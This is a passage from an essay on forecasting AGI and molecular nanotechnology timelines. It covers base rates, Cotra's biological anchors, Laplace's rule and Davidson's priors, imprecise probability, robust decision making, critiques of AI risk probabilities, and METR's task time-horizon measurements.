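Her probability falls below the initial 20% only in the last row, which requires her to believe that researchers are more likely to raise the alarm when AGI is far off than when it is close. Someone might defend that belief by arguing that AI companies talk most about AGI when they need money and go quiet when they have something to hide. But a list of failed forecasts can't establish it, because the list is evidence only of how often people raise the alarm when AGI is far off. Nobody has yet observed how often they do so when it is close.

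Counting the researchers who have raised the alarm doesn't help much either. If ten had done so independently, her 20% would rise to 30%. But they read the same papers and talk to one another, so the tenth alarm adds very little evidence to the first.

Past failure to build AGI can lower the 20% itself. Seventy years of work without AGI suggest that the problem is hard, whether or not anyone published forecasts. But a sceptic whose starting figure already accounts for those seventy years shouldn't lower it again because of bad predictions made during that time.

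### Evidence that earlier forecasters did not have

The calculation so far uses only the fact that people are forecasting AGI, not their reasons. Suppose the listener now looks at what AI systems can do and judges that such results are three times as likely if AGI is within ten years as if it isn't. That alone raises her estimate from 20% to 43%. Adding the researchers' alarm raises it to 44%, and even that extra point is doubtful if they raised the alarm because of the same results. Someone who dismisses the subject because of old false alarms therefore ignores the evidence that could matter most.

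The "three times" is hard to justify because earlier forecasters also had evidence that their predecessors lacked. Lenat had his database of common-sense knowledge. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky supported a very early date for nanotechnology by pointing out that laboratories could make arbitrary DNA sequences, and that microscope probes could position single atoms and had recently formed chemical bonds. This was real progress, but the assembler did not follow. If evidence this impressive appears half the time even when a technology is far off, it can be at most twice as likely when the technology is near, so it can't raise the listener's estimate above 33%.

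Today's AI systems can complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. This is probably better evidence that AGI is near than Lenat's database was, because these systems already do some of the work that defines AGI, whereas the database was at most a component of it. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology have no comparable evidence, since no existing machine commercially does even a small part of what an assembler would do.

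### Which past forecasts count

The listener also needs a reference class, and the obvious one is the set of all AGI forecasts. Its success rate is zero and will stay zero until AGI arrives, because no forecast of AGI's arrival can come true before then. The rate would therefore be the same whether AGI were one year or two centuries away.

This class of forecasts also unduly favors pessimists. A ten-year forecast can be checked after ten years, but a three-hundred-year forecast cannot be proved wrong until AGI arrives or three centuries pass. Some early forecasts are also unresolved. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if machines or enhanced humans surpassed people in every intellectual respect before 2005 or after 2030, and *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) kept those dates. He was right about 2005, and 2030 is four years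 away.

A broader class would include all forecasts of transformative technology, but its success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer with a degree in the subject, illustrates the problem. When President Clinton announced a national nanotechnology programme in 2000, he quoted the physicist Richard Feynman on arranging atoms one by one. Two years later, an official projection had the market exceeding a trillion dollars by 2015. The American government has since spent around $45 billion. The essay counts the results as a quiet triumph, citing nanometre-sized crystals in television screens and the fatty nanoparticles that carry the mRNA in Covid vaccines. These products are all bulk chemistry, so someone could record a success for "nanotechnology" changing the world but would have to record a failure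 for the assembler.

The same essay gives reasons for not treating AI as a repeat of the nanotechnology boom. The most famous demonstration of atomic control, IBM's 1989 spelling of its name with 35 xenon atoms, took 22 hours near absolute zero and had no commercial use. ChatGPT was both a demonstration and a product. The essay estimates that private investors have put at least ten times as much into AI as the government put into nanotechnology. Private investors are also less patient than the government, so the AI field may have less time to redefine itself quietly if AGI fails to appear.

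Forecasts that extend a measured trend are the narrowest class, and they have a much better record, at least on the quantity measured. Moravec got supercomputer speeds roughly right twenty years ahead, and forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 2025 were tolerably accurate. But this record supports only further extrapolations of speed or test scores. A forecast of AGI also needs an argument that a given speed or score amounts to AGI.

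In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by about 2045. He accepted that people might build both molecular nanobots and superintelligent AI within a century, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed. His main reason was a comparison with mathematics. Researchers can precisely state a problem such as P versus NP (roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve) and have no idea how to solve it, because they can't yet answer much easier questions that come first. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the best of their predecessors couldn't have said how far away the proof was. Aaronson had worked on AI himself, and thought the field was making exciting progress but wasn't on course to reach its final goal in anyone's lifetime. If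 forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI was many centuries or millennia away, with some chance of a surprise.

Aaronson's argument that nobody can tell how far off AI is does not support his guess that it is centuries off. Yudkowsky made this objection in a comment under the essay. He wrote that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was distant, and that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. Aird showed that the historical examples are shakier than Yudkowsky implied, but the objection doesn't depend on them. Yudkowsky concluded that ignorance leaves people with very little ability to predict either an early or a late date.

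Another commenter, Michael Vassar, objected to the comparison. He could think of almost no goal that people had reached after millennia of steady progress. Nanotechnology, he argued, belonged with precision machining, a centuries-old craft whose progress had sped up enormously in the twentieth century, so that Feynman could already foresee its endpoint around 1959. This makes the assembler sound nearly finished, whereas comparing it with P versus NP makes it sound hopeless. A base rate requires a count of similar cases, and neither comparison uses one.

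Aaronson's argument has held up better for molecular manufacturing than for AI. AI companies have made much of their recent progress by training larger models with more computing power, without first answering the easier theoretical questions. Nobody has found a similar way around the missing steps in molecular manufacturing.

### One forecaster's record

The listener could instead judge the people raising the alarm. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel did this for Yudkowsky, who by then held that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought that readers were deferring to Yudkowsky too much, and collected dramatic forecasts that Yudkowsky had made with too much confidence.

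Two short-timeline forecasts, one for each technology, have passed their dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected that the AI his small team was planning would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team was also designing a new programming language for the project.

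A third case is more open to dispute, but we can learn more from it about Yudkowsky's method. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement who find a deep insight and, with little computing power, produce an AI that rewrites itself and transforms the world almost at once. AI has since advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had considered more important than Yudkowsky did. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders still expect the final jump to be sudden.

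Several people objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the first two forecasts and has long since disowned what he wrote at that age. They also said he had hedged, since the 2001 text calls its dates "only a guess" that depends heavily on funding. They complained, too, that Garfinkel had picked out bad predictions. Garfinkel had admitted this in the post and said that a fuller survey would look better.

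Yudkowsky's writing from the time partly supports the point about hedging. In a January 1999 email, *Re: Major Technologies*, he called nanotechnology a wild card that "could stay unplayed or enter the game at any time". *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010 as the target for finishing a self-improving AI, with 2005 preferable, but said that this was "not the most likely date". Yudkowsky chose it as the probable deadline for building the AI before more destructive technologies arrived, and thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly. Neither passage gives a probability for nanotechnology, so they can't be used to measure his calibration. The 2001 forecast was wrong even with the hedges, since its whole fifteen-year range has passed.

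The best reply to Garfinkel came from a critic who wrote that anyone who breaks new ground makes big claims and gets some of them wrong, so a mixed record is "the price of entry". Cautious people who never commit themselves have no failures to collect. Garfinkel answered that he didn't dispute Yudkowsky's originality, but that whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight is a separate question. This seems right, and the critic largely granted it, since he too thought Yudkowsky overconfident. He proposed correcting for the overconfidence first and then deferring. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of some key claims and the critic gives them 10%. A reader who halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then gives it 30% of the weight and the critic's figure 70%, ends up at about 20%. Even this sympathetic method leaves the reader much closer to the critic's 10% than to Yudkowsky's 90%.

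The dispute over Yudkowsky's early errors matters less for predicting the date of AGI than its length suggests. He has since refused on principle to name years, so he has no current date to discount. His early misses are a reason to discount his confidence, but a reader who can examine the evidence directly has little need to consider the record of the person citing it.

### One method's record

It is easier to learn from a method's errors than from a person's, because a critic can find the step that failed, correct it and run the forecast again. The oldest quantitative method for forecasting AGI compares computers with brains. Moravec used it to arrive at a date of 2010, estimating that the brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. Hardware that fast existed by 2010, but nobody knew what program to run on it.

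Ajeya Cotra's report on "biological anchors", which she wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, repaired the most obvious fault. Modern AI systems learn by training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system, so she estimated the computation needed for training. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains the method and examines what became of it. It has three steps:

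1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train an AGI. Cotra used several biological comparisons and took a weighted average. Some started from the computing power of the brain and varied how far ahead the system had to plan (seconds, weeks or years). The most extravagant added up the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history and came to about 10⁴⁵ operations. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³.
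2. Estimate how fast the available computation will grow, from the amount companies will spend and the falling price of computing. Then allow for algorithmic progress, the discovery of training methods that get the same result from less computation.
3. Find the date at which the available computation reaches the requirement.

Cotra's median was about 2050. Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks this now looks about twenty years too late. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she badly underestimated algorithmic progress, putting it at about 30% a year when it was nearer 200% for leading AI models. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, her model had effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year, when the measured growth was 10.7-fold.

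Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computation of GPT-3. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, that takes about 22 years. Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress shortens this to 13 years, and correcting all the estimates shortens it to 12. This calculation is simpler than the full model, so these figures are not the model's own forecasts. When John Crox checked Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, he put in the newer figures and got 2030 instead of 2043.

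Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of 68% a year, well below what later happened in leading AI models. She then slowed the rate further, to a halving every two or three years, because she suspected that progress on a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress towards AGI. This caution seemed reasonable, but it made the forecast worse. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

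Yudkowsky had objected to the whole approach in 2021. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He saw no better reason to match brains and machines on operations, since they use operations as differently as they use power. The date depends on how much hardware there is, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge, and forecasters can graph only the first. He also expected researchers to find a route that needed less computing power well before 2050, so he thought Cotra's date was too late as well as badly founded.

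Alexander thinks the objection has held up better on the date than on the method. Progress since 2020 has been fairly smooth and has come largely from more computation, and no new paradigm has made the measurements meaningless. The main break in trend came around 2024, when companies began letting models reason at length before answering. Alexander considers this too small to be the upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind, though a defender of Yudkowsky could reasonably disagree. Yudkowsky also suspected that enlarging the GPT design would stop yielding improvements not far beyond GPT-3. Whether he was right depends on whether the new reasoning methods count as part of that design.

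We can't yet know whether Cotra's date was wrong, because AGI has not arrived. Alexander is comparing her forecast with her own corrected model and with what well-informed people now expect, though the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still has a median of 2050. The corrected model also keeps the assumption Yudkowsky attacked, that a certain amount of effective computation is enough for AGI. Much of what the model assumed about the growth of computation has proved correct, but its assumption about how much AGI requires has not yet been tested. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but defended the report because he still found its method useful for setting rough limits on the date.

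Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now regards as typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had complained that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress instead of ranges. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, an essay by the physicist Michael Nielsen, mentions the long-established finding that people tend to be too sure of their opinions. The usual remedy is to spread the probability over a wider range of dates, and its effect on a short-term forecast depends on the forecaster's initial estimate. The table uses the same kind of curve as the invented forecast at the beginning, with three different spreads.

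| Median wait | Chance within ten years, narrow spread (0.5) | Medium spread (1) | Wide spread (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 92% | 76% | 68% |
| 40 years | 0.3% | 8% | 18% |

An enthusiast who adjusts for past errors in this way becomes less sure that AGI will arrive within the decade. The same adjustment can lead a sceptic with a median of forty years, who had practically ruled that out, to accept the weak short-timeline claim.

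## Can anyone give a probability when no model is agreed on?

Most well-founded probabilities come from an accepted model or from many similar cases, and forecasters of AGI and molecular nanotechnology have neither. Knight (1921) discussed this predicament in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. A gambler can work out the chance of throwing a six because nothing favours one face of the die over another. An insurer can't deduce how often houses burn down, but can count the fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few other cases are enough like his. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for situations like the manufacturer's.

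Knight's manufacturer still judges his chances by forming one opinion about the new factory and another about how far to trust the first, and he acts on both. Knight also admitted that the difference is one of degree, since nothing is entirely unique. Someone could count how many factory extensions succeed, though Knight found it hard to imagine anyone relying on the answer. He thought people relied much more on how often the same man's judgements had proved right. AGI forecasters still use both methods, which they call reference classes and track records.

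Keynes (1937) argued in *The General Theory of Employment* that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, of a given copper price in twenty years' time, or of a new invention becoming obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he thought even the weather was only moderately so. If nobody can calculate when an existing invention will become obsolete, it is presumably no easier to calculate when one that nobody has built will arrive.

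People have to act anyway, so they rely on conventions. According to Keynes, they assume that the present is a better guide to the future than it has ever been, that current opinion already sums up the prospects correctly, and that the majority probably knows best. He expected such opinions to change suddenly and violently because so little supports them. The Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI may be an example, since it moved sharply earlier between 2021 and 2023, although the release of ChatGPT in that period gave forecasters a good reason to revise their estimates.

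### Ellsberg's urn

Knight's distinction might still make no difference to how a sensible person bets. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she had a numerical probability for every event. Despite what Keynes said, an observer could find her probability of a European war by offering her bets on it. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that don't fit this theory.

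In the version on the economics website EconPort, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. The player wins $100 if a ball of her chosen colour comes out. In the usual form of the puzzle, she chooses twice.

| Choice | Bet | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 30 |
| First | Black | 0 to 60 |
| Second | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| Second | Black or yellow | 60 |

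Many people bet on red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second, so that they know the number of winning balls both times. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who prefers red to black should think red is more likely. But yellow wins for both bets in the second choice, so someone who prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow should think black is more likely than red.

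Ellsberg was answering sceptics who had long doubted that Knight's distinction affected behaviour. He considered the choices deliberate and orderly. In his account, people who make them act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst.

A follower of Savage can reply that these people are making a mistake, as people often do with probabilities, and the urn example doesn't establish whether they are. But it does show that a probability alone doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it. A forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance might have good evidence for 20%, or might have almost no evidence and have picked a number that seemed moderate.

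### One number from a weak prior

Someone who insists on a number for the urn can argue that nothing favours black over yellow, so black has one chance in three. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned similarly when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession can also give a probability that a technology will arrive next year, if all we know is that it hasn't arrived in any year so far.

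Suppose the technology has the same chance, *p*, of arriving in each year of work, and nobody knows what *p* is. Laplace treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the work starts. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* years without success is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1).
2. By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + *m* years without success is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
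3. After *n* years of failure, the chance of another *m* is the result of step 2 divided by the result of step 1, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
4. The chance of success within those *m* years is whatever remains, which is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The field of AI research began at a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, seventy years ago. The chance of AGI within another ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. If work on molecular nanotechnology began with Drexler's book in 1986, forty years ago, the chance of achieving it in the same ten years is 10/51, or about 20%.

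Both figures satisfy the weak short-timeline claim, but AI should have the higher one, because AI systems already do a good deal of paid cognitive work and nobody has built an assembler. Molecular nanotechnology gets the higher figure only because its researchers have been trying without success for thirty fewer years. The formula doesn't account for progress, so AI would get 12% even if no computer had ever learned to play chess. It doesn't account for feasibility either, so it would assign a positive probability to a machine that the laws of physics forbid.

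The start dates are also debatable. Nanotechnology enthusiasts often date the field from a 1959 lecture by Richard Feynman, which would lower the figure for molecular nanotechnology to 13%. AI's start date might be 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, which would raise its figure to 27% and reverse the order.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, attributed the problem to the assumption that all values of *p* are equally likely at the outset. This assumption implies a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. It would give the same 91% chance to a time machine project announced tomorrow. Seventy years of failure lower the estimate, but some of the initial optimism remains.

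Laplace's rule in effect adds two imaginary years to the start of the record, one a success and the other a failure. Davidson's repair keeps the imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures. If there are *N* imaginary years in all, the chance of success in the first real year is 1/*N*. After *n* real years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. The table applies the formula to both technologies for the ten years from 2026.

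| Chance of success in the first year | AGI, starting in 1956 | Molecular nanotechnology, starting in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The forecasts for the technologies become nearly the same, because someone who expected a very long project learns little from a few decades of failure. For the same reason, the start date matters much less. But the forecast now depends heavily on the chance of success in the first year, which somebody has to choose.

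Davidson chose it using reference classes. He listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years. Listing only successes makes success look more likely, so he allowed for that and arrived at 1/300, which means a 25% chance within a century. Notable mathematical conjectures, a class he considered less relevant, have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He also found perhaps two cases of a technology transforming work and society, and derived an upper limit of 1/130 from them. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

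Another check bears directly on molecular nanotechnology. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, pointed out that the method should apply equally to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had already noted the problem that if scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies at once, and each gets Laplace's 20%, we should expect two every decade, far more than history suggests. He thought fewer than one every twenty years was reasonable, which also pushes the first-year chance below 1/100.

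Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also measured it by growth in the total work of AI researchers, or in the computation used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so much of the effort would fall in the years just ahead. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 was 4% if he counted years, 8% for researchers' work and 15% for computation. He combined these, kept some probability for AGI being impossible, and got a central estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

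A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the method, saw no sense in the idea of a clear-cut "first trial" of building AGI, let alone in giving it a probability, and called the result useless. Real research isn't a series of yearly random trials, and a project with many steps can't succeed until somebody has finished most of them.

Davidson replied that nobody has to take the draws literally. They are a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI will take, and other methods with similar inputs produce a similar spread. He tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades their probabilities were within a factor of two of his simpler model's.

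The reply works better for AGI than for molecular nanotechnology. The models agree because the step-by-step version doesn't specify how many steps remain, so there could be only one. For molecular nanotechnology, we know that several remain, since nobody has yet built even the unsupervised device that must come before the factory. The 2.9% in the table is therefore too high for molecular nanotechnology over the next ten years.

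Davidson intended his 8% only as a starting point. He described it as a reasonable view for someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard nothing since except how much effort was going into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. Such a person would still have to consider what the machines can do. If the evidence of the past few years is three times as likely when AGI is near as when it is far off, the probability rises from 8% to 21%. A weak prior is enough to give a probability, but most of the argument for a short timeline has to come from the evidence.

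### A range in place of a number

A forecaster may feel that nothing in Davidson's work justifies 8% over 5% or 12%. She could then keep the whole range from 1% to 18%. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. Her opinion is a set of probabilities, and she asserts only what is true of all of them. She rejects the strong short-timeline claim, because every figure in the range is below 50%. She neither accepts nor rejects the weak claim, because some figures are below 10% and others are above it.

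This lets her distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence, which a single number can't do. For Ellsberg's urn, she can give red exactly one in three and black anything from zero to two in three. It also explains the popular choices. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that such a person should find each option's worst expected result over her whole set and choose the option whose worst is best. Red's worst expected result is $33 and black's is nothing, so she takes red. In the second choice, the worst is $67 for black-or-yellow and $33 for red-or-yellow, so she takes black-or-yellow, without contradicting herself.

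Critics complain that a set of probabilities often fails to settle a decision when guidance is most needed. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on preparations that would save it $10 billion if AGI arrives within ten years. This is worth doing if the probability is above 10%. At 18% the government can expect to gain $800 million, and at 1% it can expect to lose $900 million. Because the set includes both figures, either choice is permissible. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule favours spending, but only by treating the highest figure in the range as correct. A sceptic could fairly object that the other figures then have no effect on the decision.

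Adam Elga gave a sharper version of the complaint in 2010. Adapted to AGI, his example has a forecaster who adopts the full range of expert disagreement and gives AGI by 2036 a probability of anywhere from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker offers her a bet that wins $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses $10 if it doesn't, then a second bet with the results reversed. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens. But each bet loses money on average at some probabilities in her range, so she may refuse the first and then the second, and miss a certain $5. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of the bets.

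Her best defence is to consider the bets together, since taking both is the better choice on every probability in her set. This works if she knows that the second offer is coming. Planners rarely know what they will be offered next, so the objection still has some force. But the government would be undecided only in some cases. The preparations would be worth buying at $50 million on every probability in the range, and at $2 billion on none. The range leaves the decision open only when the answer depends on which probability in it is right, which nobody knows. A single figure of 8% would settle the matter, but the government would then be relying on the difference between 8% and 11%, which Davidson himself didn't think meaningful.

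Choosing the ends of the range is a harder problem. If the evidence can't support an estimate of 8%, it is hard to see how it supports exact bounds of 1% and 18%. A forecaster who widens the range to be safe soon reaches 0% to 100%, and then no evidence short of AGI itself will narrow it.

### Choosing a plan first

Policy analysts have a method that lets them postpone assigning probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, described what is now called robust decision making. The analyst starts with some plans and uses a computer to test each in a very large number of possible futures. She looks for the futures in which a promising plan does badly, changes the plan to cope with them, and tests it again. Her aim is a plan that does tolerably in most of the futures, even if it is the best in none. Such plans usually begin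 with modest steps and set out in advance what would trigger bigger ones.

The invented example below has three plans and three futures. Each entry shows a plan's total cost in billions of dollars, including the harm from being unprepared. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much more the plan costs than the best plan for that future.

| Plan | AGI by 2030 | AGI around 2045 | No AGI this century | Largest regret |
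|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme now | 30 (0) | 35 (15) | 30 (30) | 30 |
| Wait for clear signs | 100 (70) | 20 (0) | 0 (0) | 70 |
| Small team, ready to expand | 45 (15) | 22 (2) | 8 (8) | 15 |

The small team is never the cheapest plan, but its largest regret is only half that of the crash programme. This comparison doesn't require any probabilities. We can then work out which probabilities would change the choice. If the two later futures are equally likely, the small team has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of AGI by 2030 is between about 8% and 54%. Two advisers who put that chance at 10% and 50% could therefore agree on the plan despite disagreeing about timelines.

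Critics reply that the probabilities are still there, implicit in the choice of which futures to include. If the analyst leaves out the first column because AGI by 2030 sounds far-fetched, waiting becomes the best plan in every remaining future. She has in effect given early AGI a probability of zero without having to defend it. She could also make the opposite mistake, by adding a bizarre catastrophe that only an absurdly expensive plan would prevent.

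This is a serious objection, and I suspect no list of futures escapes it altogether.

Defenders can answer that the analysis at least shows which judgement matters. In the example, the choice between waiting and the small team depends on whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is above roughly 8%, and people can argue about that without agreeing on a whole distribution. But the method can't justify a timeline. A planner can use it to work out how accurate a forecast has to be before it affects the decision, but she has to get the forecast itself another way.

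### Are the numbers good enough for governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that some forecasts in this field are worse than none. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them an explanation of it, and that nobody can explain the probabilities given for AI wiping out humanity. They don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events.

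A forecaster can justify a probability inductively, using similar past cases. Insurers can predict car accidents this way, and even a country's departure from the euro resembles other broken agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think that human extinction through AI resembles nothing that has happened. A forecaster can also justify a probability deductively, using a trusted model. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they can count the small impacts, extrapolate to the large ones and calculate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. There is no such model for AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates based on the brain's computing power far more tenuous.

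Without an agreed model, forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which some critics call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that the difference didn't show on the graph.

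A good track record wouldn't do much to support a forecaster's estimates of rare risks either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore put every one-in-a-million risk at 1%, ten thousand times too high, and still have an excellent record.

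Much of this also applies to timelines, where people dispute the reference classes and the models too, but the argument about rare events mostly doesn't. If a forecaster gives 10% to events that happen 1% of the time, fifty such forecasts will usually be enough to show that her probabilities are too high. About five of the events would happen if 10% were right, but probably none or one will. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves are less critical of forecasts of AI milestones, and accept that skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others.

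Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters make milestones precise by making them trivial. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought doing well on these exams would be little evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

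One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. This demand seems fair, and meeting it would lead to something close to robust decision making.

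*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a Metaculus employee, defends numerical probabilities partly because they make forecasters accountable. A pundit who says that AGI "could come soon" can never be wrong, whereas one who says 60% by 2030 can build up a record over many such forecasts. The paper also treats probabilities as a supplement to scenario planning and verbal argument. Accountability is a good reason to publish a probability, but it doesn't show that a government should rely on one before the forecaster has a record.

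### Ord's case for broad distributions

Toby Ord accepts that the evidence can't pin down a date, but he still gives probabilities. He argues in a 2026 piece for Forethought that they should be spread very widely. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Ord gives two reasons for a broad distribution. First, well-informed people from different fields have disagreed for years about when advanced AI will arrive, so anyone with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that the others see something she has missed. Second, many of these people are quite unsure themselves. Even Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for AI that matches top experts was spread over decades. Ord divides it by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of such AI during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later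 still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be ignoring almost two-thirds of the probability.

Ord also shows forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, was then at Epoch AI.

The three forecasts had medians that were far apart, but their probability distributions overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo's median has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach.

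Averaging gives a definite answer, but it depends on whom the reader includes. If three forecasters give AGI by 2036 a 75%, a 40% and a 10% chance, their average is 42%. Adding a second sceptic at 10% lowers it to 34%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. Averaging also works best when the forecasters have thought independently, but Keynes's description of people who each try to copy the majority fits this small field well.

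A broad distribution can still guide a decision. Ord wondered whether he had time to write another book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He thinks people who worry about AI often undervalue slow projects like this, while the rest of the world does too little to prepare for AI arriving early.

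There is much less to average for molecular nanotechnology. For AI, Ord could draw on several well-informed people who had published full probability distributions and revised them publicly. The nearest equivalent for the assembler is the 1995 *Wired* poll, which recorded only a single year from each researcher.

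## What supports AGI within the next few years?

The case for AGI by 2030 rests on what AI systems can now do and how quickly they are improving. The time and effort already spent on AI would, on their own, give little reason to expect it that soon. Forecasters most often cite a chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In 2026 they have also had some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. If it is, extending past trends would give dates that are too late.

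### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It is hard to tell from an ordinary benchmark score what a system could do at work, so Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring AI by the time a skilled person needs for the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

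1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI system with suitable software tools attempts each task six times. A computer scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
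3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero, to the system's chance of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive systems against their release dates. If the logarithms of the horizons lie on a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope gives the doubling time.

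The curve in step 3 has the form P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. For example, a hypothetical system with a two-hour horizon and b equal to 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Real curves can be flatter. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

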